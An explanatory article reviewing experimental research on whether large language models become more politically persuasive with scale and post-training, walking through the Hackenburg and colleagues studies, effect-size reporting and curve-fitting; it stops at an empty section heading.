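# Does AI Persuasiveness Grow with Model Scale and Post-training?

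## How is the persuasiveness of an AI model measured?

Large language models, such as those that run ChatGPT, are computer programs that produce text. Because they can write arguments and hold conversations, researchers have tried to find out how much they change people's opinions and whether larger models will change them more.

Some people expect persuasion to improve with scale, as many other abilities have. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in 2023 that AI would reach superhuman persuasion well before general intelligence (Krywko, 2025, *Researchers find what makes AI chatbots politically persuasive*). *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) offers some support for this view, reporting a strong correlation between a model's general capability and its success at shifting opinions in conversation. Others expect the gains to level off. A model that already writes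 a clear, relevant 200-word argument has little left to gain from extra size, according to a summary of the research from Bocconi University.

Persuasion is a change in a person, so studying it requires recruiting people and measuring their opinions. A program cannot check it the way it checks answers on the mathematics and coding tests that developers use.

### What can differ between two models

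In pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model, an algorithm feeds the model trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token well. Researchers measure model scale, or how large a model is, by counting its parameters or by estimating its effective compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in pre-training. For open models, whose details are public, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) estimates effective compute as six operations per parameter per token. Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters that was pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore has an estimated effective compute of 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

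Companies often keep such details secret, so researchers have to guess the scale. The same team's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is based on industry insiders' remarks that it took about ten times the compute of GPT-4. The biggest models sit at the far right of every scaling graph, so they strongly affect the fitted line, but their positions are the least certain.

Post-training is all the training that follows pre-training. It turns a text predictor into a model that answers questions and follows instructions, and it also changes how the model argues. This makes the effect of size hard to measure, because a company's larger model may also have received better post-training. To isolate the effect of size, Hackenburg and colleagues took open models of many sizes and trained each on the same 100,000 example conversations. These "chat-tuned" models differ mainly in scale. Researchers use "developer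 post-trained" models as the company released them, with post-training that outsiders cannot see.

Prompting comes last and does not change the model's parameters. A prompt is an instruction the model receives when it is used. It might tell the model to be as persuasive as possible, to rely on facts, or to tell stories.

### The standard experiment

For their conversation experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 76,977 British adults through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. Participants passed a short writing test, gave some personal details, and answered three questions about a randomly assigned political issue on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned each person to talk with a model instructed to argue for a fixed position, read a static message of about 200 words, or join a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The conversations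 averaged seven turns and nine minutes, and right afterwards participants answered the same three questions again.

The persuasive effect is the difference in average final opinion between the people a model tried to persuade and the control group. It is measured in percentage points (pp), where one point is one step on the 0–100 scale. A positive number means movement toward the position the model argued for.

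Studies that record everyone's opinion at the start still need a control group, because answers change even when nobody argues. *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* describes two problems with asking the same question twice: some people stick to their first answer to be consistent, while others take the repetition as a hint that they should change it and try to please the experimenter. The setting can matter too. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), six of the twelve topics concerned relations between people and chatbots, so merely chatting with one might have altered opinions. Comparison with a control group removes whatever affects both groups equally, but not a wish to please that arises only after a chatbot has spent nine minutes arguing one side of a question, and some of that effect probably remains in the published results.

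Other researchers ask participants for their opinion only once. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested static messages on 25,982 American adults and measured opinion only after the message. According to the 2024 preprint, *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, participants had a 75% chance of being assigned a message from a model, a 5% chance of one by a human writer and a 20% chance of no message. Asking once prevents participants from anchoring on an earlier answer, but it makes the estimated effect less precise.

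### A worked example

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 2,000 people rate a proposal for free bus travel, and half of them then talk with a model that argues for it.

| Group | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation (1,000 people) | 48.0 | 57.0 |
| Control (1,000 people) | 50.0 | 50.5 |

The raw effect is the gap between the final averages, 57.0 − 50.5 = 6.5 points. But the conversation group happened to be slightly more sceptical and started two points lower. Researchers correct for this with regression, which estimates how strongly the first answer predicts the last one. Suppose people who start one point lower end 0.9 points lower on average. The two-point difference at the start then lowered the raw effect by 1.8 points, so the adjusted effect is 6.5 + 1.8 = 8.3 points.

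A different sample of 2,000 people would have given a somewhat different result, so researchers report a 95% confidence interval. If they repeated the experiment many times, 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true effect. If individual answers have a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 28 points, the interval for the raw effect is about 4.0 to 9.0. Adjusting for people's first answers narrows it to about 7.2 to 9.4, because most of the spread in final answers was already present in the first ones. Without the first answers, researchers would need roughly five times as many people to get the same precision.

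This kind of adjustment is old and uncontroversial. Ma and Wang (2023), in *The optimal pre-post allocation for randomized clinical trials*, call it a standard technique for medical trials. The static-message study had no first answers from participants, so its team adjusted for party, ideology and political knowledge instead. These usually predict a person's opinion on a single policy less well than that person's earlier answer.

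### One effect, several numbers

The invented 8.3 points can be reported in quite different ways. The table assumes opinions follow a bell curve and counts anyone above 50 as a supporter.

| What the researcher compares | From | To | Reported as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opinion | 50.5 | 58.8 | +8.3 points |
| The same averages, as a ratio | 50.5 | 58.8 | +16% |
| Share of people above 50 | 50.7% | 62.3% | +11.6 points |
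| Odds that a person is above 50 | 1.03 to 1 | 1.65 to 1 | about +60% |
| Effect of a weaker model and of this one | 5.5 points | 8.3 points | 51% more persuasive |

The last row causes the most confusion. "51% more persuasive" compares two effects without giving the size of either, so a rise from 0.55 to 0.83 points would also count as 51%. In the conversation experiments, talking with the model GPT-4o was 2.94 points more persuasive than reading a static message, which is also reported as 41%. Together, these figures imply effects of roughly 10 and 7 points. The news site The Decoder reported only the relative figure. The abstract of the *Science* version of *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) also gives the gains from post-training and prompting as percentages, up to 51% and 27%. These percentages are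 not the share of the audience that changed sides.

Odds can mislead in a similar way. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites an experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which GPT-4, given personal data about its opponents, had a success rate of 64.4% and raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2% over a human persuader. Both numbers describe nearly the same advantage, although the second sounds far bigger. A 64.4% success rate is 64.4 successes to 35.6 failures, or 1.81 to 1, which is about 81% above even odds.

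Measuring persuasion by the share of supporters also has a weakness, because the result depends on where people started. In the example, a shift of 8.3 points would have moved nobody across the middle of the scale if everyone had started at either 10 or 90, but nearly everyone if they had started at 45. Points on the scale avoid this problem, which is a good reason to prefer them when comparing models, but they don't measure how many people would now vote yes in a referendum.

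### Log-linear relations

Scale varies enormously between models, from under a billion parameters to hundreds of billions or more, so researchers relate persuasion to the logarithm of scale. In a log-linear relation, each tenfold increase adds the same number of points:

effect = a + b × log₁₀(scale)

Here *a* is the effect at a scale of one unit and *b* is the gain per tenfold increase. With invented values of 4 points for *a* and 2 points for *b*, and scale in billions of parameters, the relation looks like this:

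| Parameters (billions) | Persuasive effect | Gain over the row above | Gain per extra billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 pp | – | – |
| 10 | 6 pp | 2 pp | 0.22 pp |
| 100 | 8 pp | 2 pp | 0.022 pp |
| 1,000 | 10 pp | 2 pp | 0.0022 pp |

The third column shows steady gains and the fourth shows sharply falling returns, but both describe the same curve. The curve is a straight line on a graph with a logarithmic horizontal axis, while on an ordinary axis it climbs steeply and then almost flattens. Hackenburg and colleagues plot their static-message results both ways, side by side, and describe the relation as one of "sharply diminishing returns".

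So persuasiveness can keep growing despite "diminishing returns." Under a log-linear relation, a developer who multiplies scale by ten every few years gets the same gain each time, at rapidly rising cost. A ceiling would require the curve to flatten even on a logarithmic axis. The static-message team therefore also fitted a log-logistic curve, which approaches a maximum, and a power law, which bends upward on a logarithmic axis. These curves can lie close together over the range of existing models but diverge at the larger scales that forecasters care about.

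A smaller problem is that the studies use different logarithm bases. The static-message study reports its slope per unit of the natural logarithm, or per roughly 2.7-fold increase in scale, so its 1.26 points become 2.9 points per tenfold increase. The conversation study reports its slope per tenfold increase, but in compute rather than parameters, so the slopes measure different things even after conversion.

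### Limits of the method

Prolific's participants volunteer to take paid surveys. The American sample leaned liberal, Democratic and female. The researchers reply that an unusually persuadable sample would inflate every model's effect but not necessarily change the shape of the curve. That seems right for the question of scale, but it is less helpful for estimating the absolute size of the effect. Attention is a harder problem. The British participants could collect their fee after two turns and most went on for longer, a sign of real interest, but they had already sat down to do a survey. The researchers who ran these conversations say it is unclear whether people would keep up long, demanding political discussions with an AI outside a survey.

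The choice of issues can also affect the results. For the static messages, the researchers chose ten issues on which an earlier experiment had shown that short texts could shift opinion, and on which the average opinion of each party's supporters was moderate. This was reasonable, because the scale leaves no room to measure a shift if nearly everyone already agrees. But the effects may not carry over to questions on which people made up their minds long ago. The conversation experiments covered 707 issues, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it, because the researchers filtered that list too.

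Participants in both studies gave their final answers within minutes. Determining whether an effect lasts or changes behavior requires other measurements. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) criticizes existing experiments for measuring only beliefs.

The weakest point is comparison across studies. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) screened 112 records for experiments that compared models with human persuaders, and could use seven. These measured opinion on five-point scales, on 101-point scales and as a plain yes or no, so the results had to be converted into standard deviations (the invented 8.3 points would become 0.30 standard deviations). This conversion doesn't correct for differences in what the studies compared. The meta-analysis found almost no average gap between models and humans,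 but both could still be quite persuasive compared with a control group. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) likewise randomized people to an AI or a human persuader, and the gap between those two is a different quantity from the effect of either one. It is safest to rank models within a single experiment, where they all faced the same issues, questions and pool of participants.

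## Do larger models write more persuasive messages?

In April and May 2024, Hackenburg and colleagues ran an early large test of model size using static messages. They had 24 language models write short political arguments and measured how much each model's arguments persuaded American readers. The results appeared as a preprint in June 2024 and in the journal *PNAS* in March 2025. Larger models persuaded more, but each increase in size added less. The researchers suspected this was because small models often failed to write a coherent message on the right topic, while large ones almost never did.

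### The models and their messages

Twenty-two of the models were open models from five families (Pythia, Qwen-1.5, Llama-2, Yi and Falcon), with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters. A family is a set of models that one developer releases in several sizes, usually with similar designs and pre-training data, so its members differ mostly in scale.

The researchers trained 22 base models, which had no previous post-training, on the same 10,000 examples of instructions paired with good answers. They first deleted examples in which the answer was a refusal or mentioned being an AI. The training did not target persuasion. Because it was identical for every model, differences in post-training could not explain why one open model beat another. The same was true of the chat-tuned models in the later conversation study.

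The team also tested whether the choice of training examples mattered. In a pilot with 2,325 participants, they compared three versions of Llama-2-7B, each trained on a different set of 10,000 examples, with Meta's own post-trained version and found no significant differences. This is reassuring, but a pilot of that size, split across four versions, could easily have missed a difference of two or three points.

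For comparison with the best models of the time, the researchers included Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. They used both as released, so the largest models had different post-training from the rest. Neither company publishes its models' sizes, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each in the main analysis, a deliberately low figure given unconfirmed reports that GPT-4 has around 1.7 trillion.

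Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words for each of ten positions, such as abolishing the electoral college or adding restrictions at the US border, for a total of 720 messages. The prompts simply asked for a persuasive argument. The benchmark was ten human-written messages, one per issue, that had been persuasive in an earlier experiment.

Participants who read an AI message were equally likely to be assigned to each of four model-size groups. The last column below is calculated from those chances and the total of 25,982 participants.

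| Size group | Parameters | Models | Readers per model (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.07–7 billion | 14 | 350 |
| Medium | 9–40 billion | 6 | 810 |
| Large | 69–72 billion | 2 | 2,400 |
| Frontier | assumed 300 billion | 2 | 2,400 |

With 350 readers and the spread of opinions assumed in the earlier worked example, the estimated effect of one small model is uncertain by about three points in either direction. The trend across all 24 models is much more reliable than the estimate for any single model.

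### How much size added

Hackenburg and colleagues put the average model size in the sample at 37.9 billion parameters. A model of that size moved readers 5.77 points (95% confidence interval 4.07 to 7.48). The effect rose by 1.26 points (0.65 to 1.87) for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of the parameter count. This equals the 2.9 points per tenfold increase given earlier (1.5 to 4.3), or about 0.9 points per doubling.

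Applied to a model with 7 billion parameters and one with 300 billion, the slope gives a gap of

1.26 × ln(300 / 7) = 1.26 × 3.76 ≈ 4.7 points,

with an interval of 2.4 to 7.0. This is not a small gap when the average effect is under six points. Yet the paper describes the frontier models as "barely more persuasive" than models a tenth of their size or less. The description fits the direct comparisons better than it fits the slope. Qwen1.5-7B and Llama-2-13B, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, were not significantly less persuasive than Claude 3 Opus. But a comparison that relies on some 350 readers of Qwen1.5-7B could miss a real gap of three points. Either those two models were unusually good for their size, or the curve flattens well before 300 billion parameters and a straight line on a logarithmic axis overstates the gap at the top.

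The slope remained when the team dropped Pythia-70M, the smallest model, whose messages readers were much more likely to recognize as AI-written. It also remained when they allowed each model family its own average persuasiveness, and when they assumed that the frontier models had a trillion parameters or more.

The slope varied between issues, with a standard deviation of 0.87 points around the average of 1.26. Messages about affirmative action had little effect, and model size added little. Messages about privatizing veterans' healthcare had a much larger effect, and the gain from size was also much larger. The researchers point out that size may multiply the effect by a similar proportion on every issue, which would produce larger gains in points on issues where people are easier to persuade.

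Individual messages varied even more in persuasiveness, with a standard deviation of 3.42 points, compared with 0.98 for differences between models of the same size. The particular message a reader saw therefore mattered more than which similarly sized model wrote it.

### Does the curve flatten?

In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues added quadratic and cubic terms to the log-linear relation to check for curvature, and found no evidence that these improved the fit. For the published version, they also fitted five different curves to participants' individual answers.

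The table compares the curves by AIC and BIC, scores that reward a close fit and penalize extra parameters. Lower is better, and the table shows how far each curve's score is from the best one. For the last column, the researchers left out one language model at a time and measured how badly each curve predicted it.

| Curve | Levels off at a maximum? | AIC, above best | BIC, above best | Prediction error |
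|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1.40 |
| Logistic | Yes | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.39 |
| Log-linear | No | 9.4 | 1.5 | 1.47 |
| Power law | No | 11.3 | 3.5 | 1.51 |
| Saturating growth | Yes | 95.4 | 87.6 | 3.17 |

The log-logistic curve fits best, though not by much. Its advantage over the log-linear curve is clear on AIC but slight on BIC, which penalizes its additional parameter more heavily. The top four curves have nearly the same prediction error. The result also depends on the guessed size of the two frontier models. When the researchers assumed 1.7 trillion parameters for them, the curves that level off did better still, by 15 to 25 AIC points.

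The team did not plan this comparison before collecting the data and calls it exploratory. It moderately supports flattening within the range they tested. The choice of curve matters far more beyond that range, where the log-logistic curve implies that a tenfold larger model would gain less than one point and the power law implies a gain of several points.

### Why were larger models more persuasive?

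To find out what the larger models did better, Hackenburg and colleagues measured several features of each message: its length, its variety of vocabulary, its readability, and its shares of moral and emotional words. They also gave each message a "task completion" score from 0 to 3, with one point for each of these:

- The message is mostly legible, with correct spelling, punctuation and grammar.
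- It is mostly about the assigned issue.
- It mostly argues for the assigned side.

Two of the researchers rated 200 messages by hand and agreed on 96.8% of the ratings. GPT-4 matched the human ratings 96% of the time, so the team used it to score the whole set. Its agreement with the human ratings was lowest, at 91.5%, on whether a message argued for the correct side.

Only task completion predicted persuasiveness. Models with an average task completion score of 2 or less had no estimated effect on readers, and the effect rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. This makes sense, since an illegible message persuades nobody and one that argues for the wrong side may push readers the other way. Larger models scored higher, and the two frontier models had perfect scores. Adding task completion to the main analysis shrank the association between size and persuasiveness toward zero, and it was no longer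 statistically significant.

They concluded from this that if larger models persuade more because they complete the task more often, and the best models already complete it every time, making models larger can add little more persuasiveness in that way. Bocconi's public summary was less careful, attributing the frontier models' advantage to legible, on-target writing and not to "some rhetorical magic."

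### What the adjustment can and cannot show

The adjustment for task completion does not show that model size is unimportant. If scale improves task completion and task completion improves persuasion, then task completion is a mediator, a step on the path from cause to effect. Adjusting for it removes the part of scale's effect that runs through it. According to the textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), only the effect that bypasses the mediator remains. *DoWhy* (2021), a paper on a software tool for causal analysis, gives an example in which a treatment has a true effect of 10, but an analyst who adjusts for a mediator gets a precise estimate of zero and cannot detect the mistake from the data.

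The total effect of size in this experiment is still the 1.26 points per logarithmic unit from the main analysis. A person who chose a 70-billion-parameter model over a 1-billion-parameter model in 2024 would have got more persuasive messages, whatever the reason. The adjusted analysis instead tests whether size matters among models that complete the task equally well.

That is the relevant question for future larger models, which will all complete the task. But the adjustment is a poor way to answer it, for three reasons.

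The task completion score is coarse. A dull message and a brilliant one both earn 3 out of 3 if they are legible, stay on topic and argue for the assigned side. The frontier models had reached the top of this scale, but 200-word arguments could still become more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that task completion may only correlate with some other quality they did not measure.

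An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose that only messages that complete the task persuade anyone. In scenario A, every such message moves readers 8 points, whichever model wrote it. In scenario B, such messages also become more persuasive as models get larger, by 0.8 points per tenfold increase in model size.

| Parameters (billions) | Messages that complete the task | Effect in scenario A | Effect in scenario B |
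|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 4.8 pp | 4.3 pp |
| 10 | 90% | 7.2 pp | 7.2 pp |
| 100 | 100% | 8.0 pp | 8.8 pp |
| 1,000 (not yet built) | 100% | 8.0 pp | 9.6 pp |

Scenarios A and B differ by at most 0.8 points across the three existing models, which is well within the uncertainty for a single small model. In both scenarios, task completion predicts persuasiveness, and adjusting for it shrinks the association between model size and persuasiveness. But the next model is no more persuasive than the last in scenario A, while in scenario B persuasiveness keeps rising at the same rate. A non-significant association with size after adjustment is compatible with either scenario.

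Another problem is that task completion was not randomly assigned. Factors such as the quality of the pre-training data may affect both how often a model completes the task and how well it argues. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation* (2025) notes that adjusting for a mediator in such cases can create a false association, known as collider bias. A 7-billion-parameter model that scores as well as one with 300 billion is probably unusually good for its size, perhaps because its developer chose better data. If that data also makes it more persuasive, comparing the two models at equal scores understates the effect of scale.

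Finally, the analysis covers only 24 models, and because scores rose with size, it offers little information about what happens when one changes and the other does not. The researchers did not design the experiment to identify mediators, and they cite critics of this approach. Bullock and Green (2021), in *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative*, argue that regressing an outcome on both a treatment and a mediator relies on implausible assumptions, and recommend building the test of the mechanism into the experiment.

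A fairly simple test would be to discard every message that fails the task, show participants only the rest, and see whether those from larger models still persuade more. With several thousand readers per model, researchers could detect a gap of two or three points. The comparisons of Qwen1.5-7B and Llama-2-13B with the frontier models in the 2024 data are a rough version of this test. They suggest a small gap but are too noisy to establish one.

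The adjustment makes it plausible that failure at the basic task explains much of the difference between very small and medium-sized models. The data also gave no sign that larger models were more persuasive because they used more emotional or moral language or wrote longer messages. But the adjustment does not show that larger models have no further advantage, and Hackenburg and colleagues say that readers should hold the inference "lightly."

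### How much room does a short message leave?

Even if larger models argue better, 200-word messages may be too short to show it. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) lists reasons why language models might be unusually persuasive, including that they have far more factual knowledge than any person, can ask people questions to learn about them, and can adapt arguments to the individual. The models in this experiment could use little of this, because their messages had room for only a handful of facts, and they had no information about the reader and could not answer objections.

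None of the 24 models was significantly more persuasive than the human-written messages, so the best models and competent human writers may have been near the limit of how persuasive such messages can be. The pattern is similar in political advertising, where effects were small regardless of message, sender or audience across 59 randomized experiments, according to Climate Advocacy Lab's *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*.

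A later conversation study by the same research group, Hackenburg and colleagues, also fits. It included static messages by GPT-4o in one experiment and by GPT-4.5 in another. GPT-4o's messages moved readers by roughly 7 points, as worked out earlier. The study reported that conversation with GPT-4.5 was 3.60 points, or 52%, more persuasive than its static messages, which implies that those messages also moved readers by about 7 points. The team estimates that GPT-4.5 had more than five times the effective compute of GPT-4o. The comparison is loose because the experiments were separate, but it gives no hint that the larger model wrote more persuasive short messages.

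The large variation between messages is evidence that models could still become more persuasive. If some 200-word texts are several points more persuasive than others on the same issue, a model that could reliably write the best ones would gain several points. But part of that variation comes from small models' failed messages, and the published figures don't separate this from real differences in quality. The researchers estimate a ceiling of roughly 12 points for these messages and note that models trained specifically to persuade might exceed it.

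### From "log scaling law" to "diminishing returns"

The claims became more modest between the preprint and the published paper. The preprint's title referred to "a log scaling law," a phrase that recalls how predictably pre-training error falls as models grow. The published title refers only to "diminishing returns" and limits the claim to "single-message political persuasion."

| Claim | Preprint, June 2024 | Published abstract, March 2025 |
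|---|---|---|
| Frontier models compared with much smaller ones | "barely more persuasive" | "only slightly more persuasive" |
| Task completion | "appears to account for" the advantage of larger models | a "potential mediator" of it |
| Further scaling | "will not much increase" persuasiveness | "may not much increase" it |

The published paper's wording is better supported than the preprint's. In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues wrote of an "imminent ceiling," but the only curve they had fitted successfully was the log-linear one, which has no ceiling. Their case for a ceiling therefore depended on task completion, the weaker of the two findings. The published paper adds the log-logistic curve as support and hedges the explanation.

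In 2024, researchers generally accepted that larger models were more persuasive, with diminishing returns. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes the relation as approximately logarithmic and suggests that training data and specialized fine-tuning may matter more beyond a certain size. However, Anthropic had reported that each new generation of its models was more persuasive than the last. All of this evidence came from models that wrote a single text. In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues had already suggested that larger models might have persuasive abilities that a 200-word text could not show, and their next experiments let the models talk with people.

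## Does scale matter more in conversation?

Larger models were also more persuasive in conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave models of very different sizes the same post-training, each tenfold increase in effective compute added about 1.8 points to the models' persuasive effect. This gain was no larger than the one the team had measured for 200-word messages. Conversations changed people's opinions more than messages did, but it is still unclear whether size matters more in conversation, because the team didn't test the same range of models in both formats.

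### Three experiments in Britain

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, ran the experiments with researchers from Oxford, the London School of Economics, Stanford and MIT. They released a preprint in July 2025 and published the paper in *Science* that December.

| Experiment | Dates | Participants | Issues | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | December 2024 to January 2025 | 29,560 | 10, then 697 | Compare 13 models, then collect conversations for training |
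| 2 | March to April 2025 | 27,605 | 697 | Test persuasion post-training on five models |
| 3 | April to May 2025 | 19,812 | 697 | Compare four models as their developers released them |

The total of 76,977 adds up the participants in each experiment, but many people took part more than once. There were 42,357 different people, counted by Prolific account number. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) mentions "nearly 77,000 UK participants", which most readers will take to mean 77,000 people. The overlap does little harm to the comparisons, because each experiment had its own random assignment. Still, someone who had argued with a persuasive chatbot in December may have been more guarded with another one in March.

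Each conversation lasted between two and ten turns. The model received one of eight randomly chosen instructions, such as to rely on facts, tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, or listen before arguing. A model's persuasive effect is therefore an average over several strategies, some of which worked poorly, so its best strategy would have done better.

Most of the comparison between models of different sizes comes from the first conversation in experiment 1, which covered only ten of the 707 issues. The researchers took these ten from YouGov, a polling company, and chose ones with moderate public support. Of the ten chat-tuned models compared, only the Llama models with 8 and 405 billion parameters appeared again in experiment 2, which covered more issues. The estimated gain from size therefore depends on about as few issues as it did in the static-message study.

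### Conversation against a static message

GPT-4o wrote the static messages in experiment 1, and GPT-4.5 wrote them in experiment 3. In both experiments, conversation with the same model was clearly more persuasive than the static messages.

| Model | Effect of its static messages | Extra effect of conversation | 95% interval for the extra effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.1 pp | +2.94 pp | 1.45 to 4.43 |
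| GPT-4.5 | 6.9 pp | +3.60 pp | 2.55 to 4.65 |

Hackenburg and colleagues report a 41% gain from conversation for GPT-4o, but the 2.94-point gain is about 48% of the 6.1 points they report for static messages. A 41% gain would imply that the static messages moved readers by about 7 points.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), however, reports two studies on controversial issues in the United States in which interactive messages were "not clearly more persuasive than a generic message." Hackenburg and colleagues contrast their own result with smaller studies like this one. The two findings may be compatible, since a small study can miss a real gap of three points.

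The comparison also doesn't show why conversation was more persuasive. An average conversation took nine minutes, while a 200-word message takes about one minute to read, so people who talked with a model also saw many more arguments. Answering someone's objections may matter a great deal, or a nine-minute essay might have worked just as well. An experiment could test this by giving some participants a text as long as a typical conversation. For GPT-4o, the advantage had nearly disappeared one month later, when the remaining effect was 3.2 points for conversations and 3.0 points for static messages.

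### How the team measured the effect of scale

Hackenburg and colleagues analyzed 17 "base" models, meaning models without any persuasion post-training. They proceeded in three steps:

1. They estimated each model's persuasive effect by comparing people who had talked with it with the control group, adjusting for everyone's first answers. Some models appeared in more than one experiment, so this gave 22 estimates for the 17 models.
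2. They fitted a straight line through the estimates, with the base-10 logarithm of effective compute on the horizontal axis. More precise estimates counted for more, and the method limited the influence of outliers. Each experiment could have its own baseline, so that a set of easier issues, for example, would not look like an effect of scale.
3. They fitted a flexible curve to the same estimates and checked whether it predicted left-out estimates better than the line did.

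Before collecting the data, the team committed to running this analysis on all models together. It had not planned the later, separate analyses of chat-tuned models and developer post-trained models.

| Models | Number of models | Number of estimates | Gain per tenfold compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 22 | 1.59 pp | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Chat-tuned | 10 | 12 | 1.83 pp | 1.42 to 2.25 |
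| Developer post-trained | 7 | 10 | 0.32 pp | −1.18 to 1.85 |

About 3% of participants left an experiment after being assigned to a group. If people who disliked the conversation were more likely to leave, the estimates could be too high. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis assuming that those who left had not changed their minds. The slopes barely moved, to 1.58, 1.83 and 0.29 points. Weighting the participants to match the British population by age, sex and education also made little difference.

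The slope for chat-tuned models is the best estimate of the effect of scale alone, because these models all had the same post-training. The slope for all 17 models is harder to interpret. The smallest models were all chat-tuned and most of the largest were developer post-trained, so this slope mixes the effect of scale with the difference between the two kinds of post-training.

For chat-tuned models in experiment 1, the fitted line is

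effect = 0.43 + 1.83 × log₁₀(compute / 10²¹)

For example, Llama 3 70B has an effective compute of 6.3 × 10²⁴, or 6,300 × 10²¹. The base-10 logarithm of 6,300 is 3.80, so the line gives 0.43 + 1.83 × 3.80 = 7.4 points, compared with a measured effect of 7.95. The table shows this comparison for all ten models, ordered by compute.

| Model | Compute (10²¹ FLOP) | Measured effect | Effect on the line | Measured minus line |
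|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 7 | 1.24 pp | 2.00 pp | −0.8 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 26 | 1.68 pp | 3.02 pp | −1.3 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 58 | 3.07 pp | 3.65 pp | −0.6 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 168 | 5.44 pp | 4.50 pp | +0.9 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 336 | 4.89 pp | 5.05 pp | −0.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 720 | 5.24 pp | 5.66 pp | −0.4 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 768 | 7.35 pp | 5.71 pp | +1.6 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 1,296 | 6.26 pp | 6.13 pp | +0.1 |
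| Llama 3 70B | 6,300 | 7.95 pp | 7.38 pp | +0.6 |
| Llama 3 405B | 36,450 | 8.70 pp | 8.78 pp | −0.1 |

The line fits well overall, and the estimates for most single models are uncertain by about a point in either direction. But effective compute does not explain all the differences between models. Llama 3 8B and Qwen1.5-32B had nearly the same effective compute, because Meta pre-trained the smaller Llama model on more text than Alibaba used for Qwen. The Qwen model was about two points more persuasive. This could be due to its larger number of parameters, the quality of its data, or some other difference between the two families.

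### Straight line or curve?

The three smallest models fall below the line, most mid-sized models are close to it or above it, and the largest is almost exactly on it. The curve may therefore rise quickly among small models and more slowly among large ones.

The flexible curve predicted results for the chat-tuned models slightly better than the line. Its advantage was 2.48 on the team's measure of predictive accuracy, with a standard error of 1.33. This is 1.9 standard errors, just short of the two that researchers usually look for, so Hackenburg and colleagues kept the straight line. For developer post-trained models, and for all models together, the line predicted at least as well as the curve.

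The results for the three Llama models are too uncertain to show whether the gains from scale flatten. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters, with about nine times the compute, added 2.7 points. Going from 70 to 405 billion, with about six times the compute, added only 0.75. The uncertainty range for the second gain is roughly −0.6 to 2.1 points, which includes both zero and the 1.4 points that the straight line gives for the same step, so the result is compatible with either no growth or steady growth.

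Hackenburg and colleagues cite theories of communication that put a hard limit on how far people can be persuaded. If these theories are right, gains in persuasiveness from scale must eventually level off, though the theories don't predict at what scale.

### Why the developer post-trained models settle so little

Among models used as their companies released them, the estimated gain per tenfold increase in compute was only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. That interval includes zero, but it also just includes the 1.83 points estimated for chat-tuned models, so the result does not show that size stops mattering once a company has post-trained its model.

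The interval is wide partly because there were only seven models. Three of the ten estimates are for the same version of GPT-4o, which appeared in every experiment. The models also cover a narrower range of compute than the chat-tuned ones, about 2.5 orders of magnitude instead of 3.7, which makes the slope harder to estimate.

The scale of most of these models is also a guess, because only the two Qwen models have published sizes. For GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and xAI's Grok-3, the team used estimates by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI development. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4.5 relies on insiders' remarks. Random errors in these estimates usually make the fitted line less steep, because overestimates of compute move points too far right on the graph and underestimates move them too far left, which spreads the points out horizontally.

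The biggest problem is that each company uses its own post-training. Two versions of GPT-4o with the same estimated compute differed by about three points, as much as the chat-tuned slope would predict from a fifty-fold increase in compute. Among open models, Qwen1.5-72B had an effect of 6.26 points when the researchers chat-tuned it and 8.68 points in Alibaba's own chat version. The second figure is almost as large as the 9.05 points of Grok-3, which has an estimated 360 times the compute. Because models of equal size can differ this much, seven models are far too few to show how much size contributes.

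The researchers found that the developer post-trained slope was significantly lower than the chat-tuned one, by 1.39 points per tenfold increase in compute (0.11 to 2.72). The two groups follow different patterns, but the result doesn't show why. Differences in post-training could be hiding the effect of scale. Persuasiveness could also level off at high compute, which would lower the slope for the developer post-trained models because most of them are large. No chat-tuned model in the study had more compute than about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly the estimate for GPT-4o. The only models above that are GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, whose true scale and post-training are not publicly known. The chat-tuned models provide the cleanest evidence on scale, but that evidence does not extend to larger future models.

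### Is the slope steeper than for static messages?

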